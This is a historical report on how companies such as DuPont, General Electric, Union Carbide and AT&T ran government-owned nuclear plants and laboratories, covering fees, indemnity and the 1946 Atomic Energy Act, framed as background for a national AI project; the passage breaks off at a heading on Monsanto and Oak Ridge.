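# Corporations Running Government-Owned Classified Laboratories: Hanford, Oak Ridge, Knolls and Sandia, and the Case of AI

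## What does it mean for a company to run a government-owned laboratory?

From 1942, the United States government had private companies run many of the secret factories and laboratories behind its nuclear weapons. The government owned the land, buildings and machines and paid the bills, while the companies supplied the managers, engineers and workers. DuPont, a chemical company, built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State until General Electric took over in 1946. Union Carbide, another chemical company, ran one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and later most of the site. General Electric also ran the Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory in New York State. The telephone company AT&T ran Sandia Laboratory in New Mexico, which did weapons engineering.

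This arrangement is usually called government-owned, contractor-operated, or GOCO, and the company, university or consortium that runs the site is called the operating contractor. The arrangement outlasted the Second World War, and sixteen of the Department of Energy's seventeen laboratories still work this way, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage*. It is newly relevant because people who call for a national AI project often point to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and companies ran most of that project's factories. In a national AI project, the government would direct the building of advanced AI and obtain the resulting model.

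### Three ways to make ammunition

GOCO has two alternatives, and ammunition shows the differences best, because the Army has obtained it in all three ways.

Frankford Arsenal in Philadelphia was government-owned and government-operated (GOGO). The Army owned the plant, federal employees staffed it, Army officers decided what it should make, and the Army's budget covered the cost. If the plant stood idle or exploded, the public bore the loss. In the 1930s, Frankford was the only American factory making military small-arms ammunition, according to *The World War II Ordnance Department's Government-Owned Contractor-Operated (GOCO) Industrial Facilities* (Shaffer, Crown and Eliason, 1996). Private firms had no military orders because the law let the Army buy from them only if they undercut Frankford's price, and they could not. The statute described in the Congressional Research Service's *The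 Arsenal Act* still requires the Army to have its supplies made in government factories wherever that is economical.

Between the wars, DuPont kept the country's only TNT plant running at a low rate to preserve the equipment and the skill, according to the Joint Munitions Command's *History of the Ammunition Industrial Base* (2010). Such a plant is contractor-owned and contractor-operated (COCO). The company puts up the capital, hires the staff and decides what to make and for whom. The government is a customer that can specify what it wants and pay for it, but if it stops buying, the company is left with the plant.

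The Lake City Ordnance Plant, near Independence, Missouri, was a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) plant. The Army's Ordnance Department owned it, decided how many cartridges of each calibre it should produce, and paid for it. Remington Arms, a DuPont subsidiary, hired and managed the workforce. The government bore almost all the financial risk, because it would have been left with a site of nearly 4,000 acres if the Army no longer wanted cartridges, while Remington would have lost only a contract.

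The roles of government and contractor have always overlapped somewhat, though Sandia National Laboratories describes the government as establishing the missions and the private sector as carrying them out. Remington had a say in what the government was buying at Lake City. It helped choose the site, comparing three candidates on sixteen considerations, and had a veto over the builders. The War Department also had a say in how Remington would work, and rejected the first layout of the factory buildings because it wanted plain rectangular ones that would adapt more easily to changing orders.

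### What the contractor earns

Under cost reimbursement, the government pays what the work costs instead of a price agreed beforehand. If an operating contractor spends $100 million in a year on wages, materials and power, the government reimburses the $100 million. Anything the contractor receives beyond that is its fee.

If a contractor's costs for the year are $100 million, a contract with no fee reimburses that amount and the contractor earns nothing. With a fee of one dollar, it receives $100,000,001, and with a fee of 5 percent of cost, it receives $105 million and earns $5 million.

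Now suppose the work overruns and the year's costs come to $120 million. The contractor with no fee still earns nothing, and the one with a one-dollar fee still earns a dollar, but the contractor on 5 percent earns $6 million. It has earned an extra $1 million by spending an extra $20 million, and cutting costs would have reduced its fee. *Acquisition in World War II* reports that American contractors worked on such terms in the First World War, and that the government afterwards abolished the percentage-of-cost contract as one of the abuses of that war.

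The usual replacement was a fixed fee. If the two sides estimate the cost at $100 million and agree on a fee of $5 million, the contractor receives $5 million whether the work costs $90 million or $120 million. This removes the reward for waste but does not reward thrift. Neither does a fee of a dollar or of nothing, because in every case the government reimburses wasteful spending along with useful spending. Only a fixed price would put the contractor's own money at stake, and nobody could sensibly quote one for a kind of factory that had never existed. A fee can also follow output, where the output can be counted. At Lake City the Army set Remington's fee per thousand rounds, which gave the company a reason to produce quickly, and revised the rate as the war went on.

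A fee of one dollar is economically the same as no fee. The dollar gives the contract a nominal fee and lets the company say publicly that it made no profit. Either way, the company needs another reason to take the job, such as patriotism or what its staff will learn. It will also want protection from loss, since a contractor that makes no profit has little reason to accept risk. This makes indemnity important, which is the government's promise to bear losses and claims that would otherwise fall on the contractor. DuPont, General Electric and AT&T each agreed to a different version of this arrangement.

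### From powder plants to the Manhattan Project

In the summer of 1940, with France defeated and Britain short of arms, the United States could make very little ammunition. *A brief history of the munitions industrial base* (Acquisition Talk, 2022) quotes an estimate that the six government arsenals and four smokeless powder plants (two public, two private) could have supplied at most 5 percent of what the war eventually required. The Ordnance Department decided to build a national network of new plants at public expense and have companies run them, an arrangement known as government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO). DuPont received the first contract in July 1940, for a smokeless powder works in Indiana. The War Department had 22 GOCO plants under construction by December and 17 in operation by the end of 1941.

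Lake City shows the pace. On 3 September 1940, Remington first heard that the government wanted its services. A week later it had a letter authorising it to start, and in November it signed the formal contract. Builders broke ground on 26 December. The plant produced its first loaded cartridges on 12 September 1941 and had delivered more than five and a half billion rounds by the end of the war.

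Shaffer and colleagues count 77 GOCO plants in the programme. The Joint Munitions Command counts 84 built out of 112 authorised, so the total depends somewhat on what counts as a plant. Outside ammunition, most of the new factories for aircraft and aircraft engines were also GOCOs, according to the National Council on Public History's *American World War II Home Front Heritage City Criteria Essays* (2025).

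The government owned the plants chiefly because private firms did not want to. A smokeless powder plant has almost no civilian market, and the First World War had left munitions makers with idle capacity and a reputation as "merchants of death". By the autumn of 1943 the War Department had decided that it had too much ammunition, and output of small-arms rounds fell from 20 billion in 1943 to 6.5 billion in 1944. Many plants had orders to cut back within months of starting up, which might well have bankrupted a firm that had invested its own capital in one. Instead the government absorbed the loss, and after the war it sold or handed over some fifty plants that it no longer needed. In the 1950s, when the Defense Department was trying to privatise its factories, the Ordnance Department also argued that a private owner, needing to break even, would convert a plant to civilian goods in peacetime,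 and the government would have to build the industry again for the next war.

The Army could have tried to build more arsenals and staff them itself instead of hiring companies to run its plants. Its existing arsenals preserved blueprints and know-how and taught contractors a great deal, but they were small and had far too few managers to run dozens of large factories. Army planners looked above all for production engineers, skilled workers and executives who understood mass production, and cared less whether these people had handled explosives. Coca-Cola, Quaker Oats and Eastman Kodak all operated military plants. A company could also hire and pay people without following civil service rules, which was still an advantage fifty years later. According to the National Academies' *GOCO ARL Option*, a committee that considered turning the Army Research Laboratory into a GOCO in the early 1990s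 put the average salary of contractors' scientists and engineers at $70,000, against $52,700 for those in government. The same committee expected the change to weaken the laboratory's connection with the Army, and noted that decades of audits, salary caps and other federal controls had eroded much of the freedom contractors were supposed to have.

In 1941 committees of both houses of Congress criticized the programme, complaining that the Army was building needless plants because it could not make large corporations convert the ones they had. They were partly right about the corporations, but their argument was weaker for powder and TNT, because hardly any existing plants could be converted to make them. The complaint lapsed after Pearl Harbor.

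When the Army took charge of the atomic bomb project in 1942, it already had two years' experience of owning plants that companies ran. Some of the same companies worked on the bomb. DuPont, the first of the munitions contractors, went on to run Hanford, and Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak, ran the Y-12 uranium plant at Oak Ridge. General Leslie Groves, the project's director, had previously overseen the Army's construction programme, which included the munitions plants. The great difference was that DuPont had made smokeless powder for decades before it made more at the Indiana works, whereas no company had ever made plutonium. The project also extended the arrangement to research. At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, the government owned the site and the equipment, and the University of California employed the staff.

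### What Congress required in 1946

This arrangement rested on wartime contracts. The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave it a permanent legal basis and gave the facilities a civilian owner, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a forerunner of the Department of Energy.

The Act gave the AEC ownership of all "fissionable material", meaning plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else the AEC found capable of releasing substantial energy by a chain reaction. Private persons could hold some with permission, for research or medical treatment for example, but could not own it. The Act also made the AEC the exclusive owner of the facilities that produced such material, except for facilities that were useful in research and produced too little to make a bomb within a reasonable time. In principle, therefore, a company could own a small research reactor but not the plutonium it produced.

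The Act was much less strict about who ran the plants. It allowed the AEC to produce fissionable material itself or hire contractors to do so in AEC facilities. The Act thus required government ownership but not contractor operation, which the AEC chose by continuing the Army's practice. Any production contract had to forbid unauthorised subcontracting and require the company to submit reports, admit inspectors frequently, and follow the AEC's safety and security rules.

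The third subject was information. Congress created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power, except what the AEC decided it could safely release. Contractors had to promise in writing not to give any employee access to Restricted Data until the FBI had investigated the employee and the AEC had approved the access. Disclosing the data with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty.

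An ordinary government secret becomes secret when an official classifies it. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* explains that Restricted Data is instead "born classified", meaning that it is classified from the moment somebody thinks of it or writes it down, even if the government doesn't own it and didn't pay for it. An early draft of the bill would have controlled only the related technology and left basic science free, but the drafters found it hard to separate the two, and the final version covered both. If a company did its own research in neighbouring fields, the law therefore restricted some of what its scientists knew, whichever building they were in.

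### Factories and laboratories

Several of the most important of these sites were very large factories, though people often call them all laboratories. Hanford's reactors turned uranium into plutonium by the kilogram. K-25 and Y-12, both at Oak Ridge, separated the fissile isotope uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, K-25 by forcing a gas through porous barriers and Y-12 with electromagnets. Knolls did research and development on reactors, and Sandia engineered the parts of a weapon that surround its nuclear core. Oak Ridge National Laboratory began in 1943 as Clinton Laboratories, with a pilot reactor used to test the Hanford process, and became a research centre after the war.

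A government that owns a factory can specify the output it wants in kilograms or cartridges and check whether it gets them. It cannot specify a laboratory's discoveries this way, and it may depend on the contractor's own scientists to tell it whether the work is any good.

The Department of Energy now has its laboratories run under management and operating (M&O) contracts, which can also cover production plants. A federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC), by contrast, is a research institution with a particular official status. It exists to meet a long-term need that neither the sponsoring agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. It has privileged access to government information, and in return it may not use that access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. In 2021 there were 42 FFRDCs, 16 of them under the Department of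 Energy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021). That study calls the centres a special type of GOCO, which fits Los Alamos or Sandia well enough but is less apt for the research organisations RAND and MITRE, independent corporations that also run such centres. Lake City is still a GOCO but has never been an FFRDC.

The table lists the sites most relevant to this report, the companies that ran them and the initial fee for each. Dates start from the first contract.

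| Site | Kind | Operator | Years | Initial fee, on top of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford | Factory (plutonium) | DuPont | 1942–1946 | One dollar |
| Hanford | Factory (plutonium) | General Electric | 1946 to mid-1960s | One dollar |
| K-25, Oak Ridge | Factory (uranium) | Union Carbide | 1943–1984 | Fixed fee |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Factory (uranium) | Tennessee Eastman | 1943–1947 | Fixed fee, rising with the number of production units |
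| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Factory (uranium, later weapon parts) | Union Carbide | 1947–1984 | Fixed fee |
| Oak Ridge National Laboratory | Laboratory | Union Carbide | 1948–1984 | Fixed fee |
| Knolls | Laboratory | General Electric | 1946–1993 | Covered by the Hanford contract |
| Sandia | Laboratory | AT&T, through its subsidiary Western Electric | 1949–1993 | None |

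## Why did DuPont and General Electric agree to run Hanford?

DuPont took on Hanford reluctantly. In September 1943, nine months after it accepted the job, DuPont, the government and the University of Chicago signed the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, an agreed account of how DuPont came to take the job and what might go wrong. The memorandum is the fullest contemporary source on the decision, but it is not neutral, because DuPont was about to sign its final contract and wanted the dangers and its own reluctance in writing first.

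### From lent engineers to a letter contract

In August and September 1942, the Army asked DuPont to lend chemical engineers to the University of Chicago, where scientists were working out how to make plutonium. The Army told the company only that the work had great military importance. On 3 October DuPont accepted a second job, helping to design a small chemical recovery plant. The company still did not know how the material to be recovered would be made or what it was for.

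DuPont learned the purpose in November, when the government asked whether a large plutonium plant was feasible. A DuPont team that included Crawford Greenewalt, a chemical engineer who later became the company's president, spent three days in Chicago reviewing the research. DuPont reported grave difficulties but no obviously fatal ones, provided that experiments nobody had yet done turned out well. Because of the war, the government then asked the company to go straight to large-scale production without waiting for the information that engineers would normally want first.

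DuPont did not accept at once. It had learned that researchers were pursuing two other processes for making a bomb material, and according to the 1943 Memorandum, it suggested that the government compare all three before choosing. A committee of five, including three DuPont employees, made the comparison in six days. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says General Groves put the company's men on the committee to draw DuPont further into the project. That could be true even if the comparison was DuPont's idea.

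On 2 December Greenewalt was back in Chicago, where he watched the physicist Enrico Fermi run the first controlled nuclear chain reaction. Greenewalt later said he had not thought the test crucial, since the scientists would have found a way to try again if it had failed. After the committee reported, the government repeated its request, DuPont again said it lacked experience, and the government insisted. On 21 December 1942 the company signed a letter contract, a short agreement that lets work start while the full contract is negotiated. The two sides signed the full contract on 6 November 1943, according to the official history by the Manhattan District (1946), the Army organisation that ran the bomb project. By then DuPont had been building at Hanford for months.

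### Why DuPont held back

DuPont had experience in chemistry but had never run a process that involved radioactivity, and as far as it or the government knew, no American company had worked with nuclear physics. Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president, later said in an interview quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* that the request was like being asked for perpetual motion. Greenewalt recalled that nobody could assure the company that a reactor would run at the necessary power, that chemists could separate the plutonium, or that the plutonium would make a bomb.

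DuPont also feared for its reputation. It had supplied about 40 percent of the Allies' gunpowder in the First World War, at a large profit, and critics of the "merchants of death" later accused it of stirring up war to sell more. Carpenter considered the accusation baseless but thought DuPont might face it again, and it would be harder to answer if the company had made money from a secret weapon far more destructive than gunpowder.

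DuPont also risked an accident. Carpenter called the conceivable losses "appalling—cataclysmic", because no one was certain that the reaction would stay under control, and a runaway reaction might devastate the surrounding country. DuPont was used to explosions and had a good safety record in a dangerous industry, but an explosion in a powder mill did not force the evacuation of a district. An accident at Hanford could have produced claims larger than the company could pay.

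The government's only argument against these objections was the war. Officials told DuPont that enough plutonium might by itself bring victory, that the enemy was probably trying to make it too, and that the only defence against its use was to use it in return. Groves added that the President and his advisers wanted the project to go ahead. Greenewalt recalled that after this "it became a question of patriotic duty". Executives tend to remember their own motives favourably, but this explanation is believable because DuPont asked for very little beyond protection from loss.

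### A plant that nobody could price

In a reactor, which wartime engineers called a pile, uranium sits in a large block of graphite. The uranium gives off neutrons, the graphite slows them down, and other uranium atoms absorb them. Some of these atoms split, releasing heat and the neutrons that keep the reaction going, while others turn into plutonium. After about three months, workers push the uranium out, let it cool under water for two months, dissolve it in acid and extract the plutonium. They do all of this by remote control behind thick shielding. At Hanford the discharged uranium would contain about one part plutonium in 4,000.

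DuPont was to build a plant at Hanford that would produce about a pound of plutonium a day. By September 1943, when the company had been at work for most of a year, scientists had made a total of about four-millionths of a pound (roughly two milligrams), using a different method. Hanford would have to produce 250,000 times that amount every day.

DuPont would normally have developed such a plant in stages, from the laboratory to a small trial works, then a pilot plant, then a first full-sized unit, but there was no time. The company built a small trial reactor, which the government placed at Oak Ridge, but had to design Hanford at the same time, so it could not learn from the smaller reactor's performance. In any case, the trial reactor would run at no more than 0.4 percent of the capacity of one Hanford reactor, and it differed in some critical respects, such as being cooled by air instead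 of the water Hanford would need.

Cooling was the hardest part of the design. Each of the three Hanford reactors was to give off 250,000 kilowatts of heat, and together they would release about three-quarters of the authorised power output of the Grand Coulee Dam. Water would carry the heat away, but it also absorbs neutrons, and too much would stop the reaction. So the engineers planned to keep only about 400 gallons in the reactor at any moment while pumping 30,000 gallons through it every minute, which meant the water crossed the reactor in less than a second. It ran through aluminium tubes, in a gap less than a tenth of an inch wide around the uranium. If the water corroded the thin aluminium or left deposits in the gap, tubes would leak or block.

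A reactor that had run for some time would stay dangerously radioactive for months after it stopped, so nobody could count on repairing it. A series of small leaks might mean abandoning it for the rest of the war. In the design that the 1943 Memorandum describes, each reactor had about 1,500 tubes, and the failure of as few as 15 in the most critical positions might have made the reactor inoperable.

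The three parties also described how a reactor might blow up if the water supply failed, the control rods jammed and every automatic safety device failed or acted too late. The water still in the tubes would begin to boil within three seconds. Because water absorbs neutrons, losing it would speed up the reaction, which would boil away more water. Within seconds the aluminium would melt, then the uranium, and both would vaporise and burst the reactor apart. The uranium vapour would burn in the air and form radioactive smoke that would kill or injure people until the wind diluted it. The scientists believed that the reaction would slow as it heated up and level off in time to prevent this, but they could not be certain. Even if it did, hot uranium might burn if air reached it. The government therefore looked for a site with no town of more than 1,000 people within twenty miles of the operating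 area, and DuPont laid out the reactors six or seven miles apart.

A fixed-price contract needs a known product, quantity and cost, and the parties knew none of these. According to the Manhattan District, the contract required DuPont only to make all reasonable efforts to meet product specifications that the two sides would agree on later, and the Army did not supply even a tentative one until December 1944. The quantity was uncertain because the scientists knew how much heat the reactors would release for each gram of plutonium produced only to within 20 percent. The Army had first planned four reactors with an output of about 600 grams a day, then settled for three with an estimated 450 grams. Because the output was uncertain, the parties defined the plant as three reactors of a certain size, regardless of how much they produced. DuPont had calculated the cost before it finished studying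 the process or designing the plant, and offered its figures only as rough estimates.

Reimbursing DuPont's costs and paying it a fee, as at the Army's munitions plants, would have solved the problem of price but would not have eased the company's fears of ruin and of looking like a profiteer.

### One dollar, all costs and no liability

The government agreed to reimburse everything DuPont spent on the work, including a share of the company's general and administrative expenses, and to cover any losses. DuPont could also keep its employees on company salaries, which were 1.5 to 2.5 times what the government or a university paid for equivalent work. DuPont had learned why this mattered from the engineers it lent to Chicago in 1942, who had gone onto the university's payroll and lost the benefits of a DuPont career. Few of its best managers would have volunteered for Hanford on those terms,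 because the company had so much other war work for them.

DuPont wanted neither a fee nor patents. General Groves wrote in his memoir, quoted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example*, that the contract provided for a fee of one dollar "for purely legal reasons". The plant cost about $350 million, according to TIME, so even a 1 percent fee would have been about $3.5 million. DuPont did not receive the dollar until the government closed the contract in 1950.

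The indemnity was more unusual than the fee. DuPont argued that it would be unjust to put its own resources at risk, since it was doing the work only for the war. It promised to work as safely as its judgement and the advice it received would allow, but it refused responsibility for the results of that judgement and for anything its employees on the project did or failed to do. The government accepted that responsibility, agreeing to pay for DuPont's mistakes as well as its bad luck, and took full responsibility for the plutonium as soon as DuPont delivered it. At DuPont's request, President Roosevelt's science adviser Vannevar Bush wrote to the President to explain what the government was taking on. Roosevelt initialled the letter, and DuPont kept a photographic copy.

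These terms gave DuPont no financial reason to be careful, but it had other reasons. Its own staff worked beside the reactors, a disaster would have ruined its reputation whoever paid the claims, and scientists in Chicago had to agree to any major technical decision before the company acted on it. DuPont finished the plant without a major accident, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. This is good evidence that DuPont was careful, but much weaker evidence that the contract ensured care, since a careless company could have signed the same one.

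The contract also let DuPont leave nine months after the war ended. Groves recognised that the combination of full reimbursement, protection from loss and a right to leave had no precedent. He persuaded the comptroller general, the government's chief auditor, to accept these terms because they secured a single large firm that could do the whole job.

### Chicago's research and DuPont's plant

DuPont had not helped discover how to make or separate plutonium, and the agreement kept the company out of most of the remaining research. The University of Chicago would study the process, the chemistry and the health hazards, and DuPont would use the results to design, build and run the plant. The university would also try to answer any further questions DuPont had. It had to agree to each major technical decision before DuPont acted on it, but it did not guarantee that the process would work or be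 safe. DuPont guaranteed nothing either, and offered no opinion on whether plutonium would make a weapon. So if the plant had failed despite everyone's best efforts, neither would have owed the government anything.

The line between research and engineering also offered DuPont a way to avoid liability. The company built the trial reactor at Oak Ridge but left the University of Chicago to operate it. At the end of 1942, Greenewalt noted in his diary that if DuPont's staff trained there while Chicago was responsible, the company would get what it wanted and "duck liability".

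Some of the scientists resented the arrangement. Eugene Wigner, the physicist whose group had worked out the water-cooled reactor, felt that DuPont had pushed him aside. He had favoured water while DuPont was still considering helium, and when the company adopted his concept in February 1943, he complained that it had wasted two months. He also accused DuPont of trying to monopolise the new industry and offered to resign. Greenewalt, meanwhile, was dismayed to find the Chicago laboratory poorly organised, with no operating plan and no clear idea of what it expected DuPont to do. The engineers wanted to fix each part of the design early so that they could order materials and design the next part around it, while the scientists wanted to keep improving the design as they learned more.

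In August 1943 Groves had a committee hear the complaints, along with a proposal for a second type of reactor that used heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen) instead of graphite. The committee praised DuPont's work but recommended building several heavy-water reactors with a different contractor. Groves approved only a small experimental heavy-water reactor. DuPont had asked for something close to this because it did not want to divert people from Hanford. The scientists could check DuPont's designs, but Groves listened to the company about what to build next.

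### Did DuPont's spare tubes save the first reactor?

DuPont's reputation at Hanford comes largely from one episode. The first reactor, B, started up on 26 September 1944. When the operators raised its power to about 9,000 kilowatts, the reaction weakened and eventually stopped. Some hours later the reactor could run again, but then the reaction faded as before.

The reactor stopped because of xenon-135, a gas that forms in the fuel as the fragments of split uranium atoms decay. Xenon-135 absorbs neutrons far more readily than any other substance then known, and as it accumulated, it absorbed neutrons that the chain reaction needed. After the shutdown, the xenon decayed, halving about every nine hours, until the reaction could start again. DuPont solved the problem by loading more uranium, which produced more neutrons. It had room for the extra uranium because it had built the reactor with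 2,004 tubes instead of 1,500. About 400 of the tubes lacked water fittings, which DuPont's crews added that December.

Atomic Archive gives the usual account, that the foresight of DuPont's engineers rescued the project after scientists had complained that the company was too cautious. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Control Room*, Greenewalt called the extra tubes "the thing that saved us". Whether the tubes saved the project is a separate question from who deserves the credit.

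The claim that the reactor would not have worked at all with 1,500 tubes is probably wrong. According to the Manhattan District's history, physicists predicted after the trouble began that the reactor could sustain 94,000 kilowatts with 1,600 tubes in use and 216,000 with all 2,004, with some improvement later as impurities in the reactor burned away. The prediction was a little low, because the reactor reached its full 250,000 kilowatts in February 1945 with 2,002 tubes loaded. But it implies that a reactor with 1,500 tubes would have run, though at well under half its intended power.

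The loss of output would still have been serious. DuPont's planners assumed that each 1,000 kilowatts would yield about a gram of plutonium a day, that the reactors would run at 75 percent efficiency, and that the chemists would recover 80 percent of the product. On those assumptions, three reactors at full power would deliver 450 grams a day, and three reactors held to 94,000 kilowatts each would deliver about 170. The government had said in 1943 that it needed plutonium in batches of at least 15 kilograms, which would take 33 days at the full rate and almost three months at the lower one. The bombs of 1945 needed much less than 15 kilograms each, but even with all its tubes, Hanford had barely enough plutonium for the two explosions that summer. These figures broadly support the recollection of a DuPont participant, held by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, that they could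 not have produced plutonium at the planned rate without more fuel. The spare tubes probably kept production on schedule, which in 1945 mattered nearly as much as keeping the reactor working.

Sources disagree about who deserves credit for the extra tubes. Bankoff (2004), in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, credited Hood Worthington, the head of DuPont's design work, who had ordered a one-third margin over the calculated minimum of about 1,500 tubes. Bankoff, who had worked on the project, regarded such a margin as normal practice in chemical engineering. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History instead credits George Graves, Greenewalt's assistant, whose colleagues wrote a comic verse about his demand for "stuff to spare" in case the physicists, or "longhairs", had missed something. But it adds that John Wheeler, a physicist from the Chicago laboratory who worked regularly with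 DuPont, had urged Graves to make that demand.

A year before the start-up, DuPont, the university and the government signed a warning that by-products might "poison" the reactor and that it would need some reactivity in reserve. Nobody foresaw how strong the effect would be. Temperature changes in the trial reactor at Oak Ridge had masked it. A physicist's specific worry and DuPont's general habit of overbuilding both seem to have favored adding extra tubes. The contract also helped, because DuPont could charge the government for 500 tubes that, by the calculations, the reactor did not need. Under a fixed-price contract, the company would have paid for them itself.

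### DuPont leaves, and returns

DuPont had no reason of its own to run Hanford after the war and intended to leave. Groves and the Secretary of War, Robert Patterson, both appealed to Carpenter to stay, with Groves citing the national welfare and the company's experience. Because Congress was slow to create the AEC, Carpenter agreed to extend the contract, but only to the end of October 1946. General Electric took over on 1 September. Even during the war, DuPont had shown little interest in a future nuclear business. It had resisted work on heavy water and had objected to using the Hanford reactors to make polonium, a short-lived element that the bombs needed to start their chain reaction, though it did make some.

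Four years later the government turned to DuPont again because it had the most relevant experience. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and President Truman had decided in January 1950 to develop the hydrogen bomb. The AEC wanted new reactors to make more plutonium, as well as tritium, a form of hydrogen for the new weapons. DuPont agreed in 1950 to build and run what became the Savannah River plant in South Carolina on the same terms as Hanford, according to TIME. The government would pay all costs, including salaries, and DuPont would hand over any patents and receive a fee of one dollar.

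Greenewalt, by now the company's president, told its 122,000 stockholders that DuPont had not wanted the job. He had asked for a personal request from Truman, who sent a short letter some six months after DuPont had become involved. The company reproduced the signed letter in its publicity and in papers for Congress. DuPont still feared the "merchants of death" label. It now also resented the three antitrust suits the government had filed to break it up, which led the columnist Arthur Krock to observe that Washington was trying to make DuPont bigger and smaller at the same time.

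DuPont's second agreement, in 1950, helps to explain its first. In 1942 the company could say that it knew nothing about reactors and that nobody could price the work. By 1950 it knew more about building reactors than almost anyone and could presumably have bargained for a real fee. It again asked for a dollar, which suggests that concern for its reputation had always been a bigger reason for the token fee than technical uncertainty.

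DuPont also worked with far less outside review at Savannah River than it had at Hanford, where Groves and the Chicago scientists had examined its decisions one by one. The AEC chose the general concept, a heavy-water reactor that its Argonne laboratory had devised, and decided how large the reactors should be and what they should make. DuPont's engineers settled nearly everything else. They worked quickly, finishing the first of five reactors in July 1953, about two years after starting to build it. But as the company learned more, the government became less able to judge its work independently.

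### General Electric's price was a laboratory

When DuPont insisted on leaving Hanford, Groves considered Monsanto but thought it too small to take on more work. Monsanto was already running the laboratory at Oak Ridge. General Electric was large enough and had an interest in the uses of atomic energy. It had helped Hanford during the war by developing the welding method that DuPont adapted to seal uranium in aluminium cans. But the company was converting its factories back to civilian production, worried about liability, and did not know what law Congress would pass. Its president, Charles Wilson, accepted on 28 May 1946 after continued pressure from the War Department.

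Like DuPont, Wilson spoke of the national interest, agreed to a fee of one dollar, and required the government to cover all costs and protect the company from unusual and unpredictable hazards. He also reserved the right to withdraw if the coming atomic energy law imposed conditions that General Electric, as sole judge, found unacceptable.

In return, though, General Electric's contract provided for a new government-owned laboratory, something DuPont had never asked for. It would be at Knolls, five miles from General Electric's main works at Schenectady, New York, and the company could pursue atomic power there, according to the Department of Energy's *Postscript*. The War Department put the cost at $20 million. TIME reported that the laboratory would have a reactor, particle accelerators and a "hot lab" for radioactive materials, that its main aim would be power for peaceful purposes, and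 that it would work closely with a research laboratory that General Electric was building for itself.

This was a good deal for General Electric, which made generators and turbines. If reactors were going to replace coal furnaces in power stations, the company needed engineers who understood them. The Atomic Energy Act, which became law that August, limited private ownership and left the company few ways to train such engineers at its own expense. At Knolls, it could learn at public expense, near its own scientists. In return, the government kept Hanford running without paying a commercial fee. Both companies worked for a one-dollar fee, but DuPont treated its contract as a wartime duty with an end date, while General Electric was preparing for a business it expected to enter.

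General Electric had difficulties at Hanford from the start. When it arrived, the graphite in the reactors was swelling and bending the tubes that ran through it. The Army had already shut down the B reactor in March 1946 and reduced the power of the other two, partly to protect the future supply of polonium. The country's bombs needed polonium, half of which decays in 138 days, so without a working reactor they could have become useless within months. Early in 1947 an AEC official complained that General Electric was putting houses and waste tanks ahead of production, and the AEC's scientific advisers recorded "some doubt" that it could build replacement reactors. A company vice-president answered that steel, cement and pure graphite were much harder to get without a war emergency, and that the maker of the graphite had closed its plant. The doubts turned out to be exaggerated. General Electric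 completed a new reactor at Hanford in October 1949, eighteen months after starting to build it, and another a year later.

The AEC was willing to continue the exchange. In 1951 it extended General Electric's contract, which still covered both Hanford and Knolls, by five years to 30 June 1956, as Physics Today's *Plutonium Production* (1951) reported.

### Knolls turns from power stations to submarines

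By then Knolls was no longer doing quite what General Electric had wanted it for. It is a clear example of the AEC's shift from hopes for the peaceful atom to the demands of national security, the central theme of *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the agency's official history for 1947 to 1952.

The first big project at Knolls was a power breeder, a reactor that would generate electricity while making more fissile material than it consumed. The project closely matched General Electric's own interests. But early results raised doubts about the breeding, and the Navy wanted a reactor that could drive a submarine underwater for weeks. In 1950 the AEC stopped work on the breeder and assigned Knolls to design a submarine reactor. The engineers could reuse some of their work because both designs used liquid sodium as the coolant.

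They built a prototype at West Milton, north of Schenectady, and then a second reactor for the submarine USS Seawolf, which the Navy commissioned in 1957. The sodium system leaked, and the Navy soon replaced it with a water-cooled reactor of the kind Westinghouse, General Electric's main rival, had developed for USS Nautilus. Knolls also switched to water cooling and continued to design reactors for submarines and surface ships. It worked directly for the weapons programme too. In the 1953 budget year it had two projects, worth about $2 million, supporting the plant DuPont was building at Savannah River.

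The 1946 bargain had a weakness for General Electric. The company's reward was a research mission, and the government, which owned the laboratory and paid for it, could change that mission whenever its needs changed. DuPont ran no such risk, since it had asked for nothing that the government could later redirect. General Electric still benefited, because designing submarine reactors teaches people a good deal that is useful in a power station, and it went on running Knolls for the Navy's programme until 1993.

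## How did Union Carbide come to run Oak Ridge?

Union Carbide took over Oak Ridge one site at a time. It ran the K-25 uranium plant from 1943, added the Y-12 plant in 1947, and took on the research laboratory in March 1948. There was little argument over the two plants, but scientists at the laboratory expected a university to run it. The AEC had publicly chosen one, then reversed its decision in the week of Christmas 1947.

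### Three sites in Tennessee

The Army built Oak Ridge mainly to separate uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium. At K-25, molecules containing the lighter isotope passed through the porous barriers slightly more easily, so each stage in a long series enriched the gas a little. At Y-12, the magnets bent beams of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter atoms followed a tighter curve into a separate collector. The third site, code-named X-10, held Clinton Laboratories, where DuPont had built its trial reactor and a small plant for extracting plutonium.

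During the war, a Union Carbide subsidiary, Carbide and Carbon Chemicals, ran K-25. Tennessee Eastman ran Y-12, and the University of Chicago ran X-10, sparing DuPont that responsibility. After the war, K-25 became the main source of enriched uranium, and Y-12 turned to machining weapon parts. Tennessee Eastman asked the government to relieve it of running Y-12, and Carbide took over that plant too, according to a short history published by Y-12.

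The Monsanto Chemical Company replaced the University of Chicago as operator of X-10 in July 1945. The laboratory had no production target, and nobody had settled its peacetime purpose.

### Monsanto wanted a reactor

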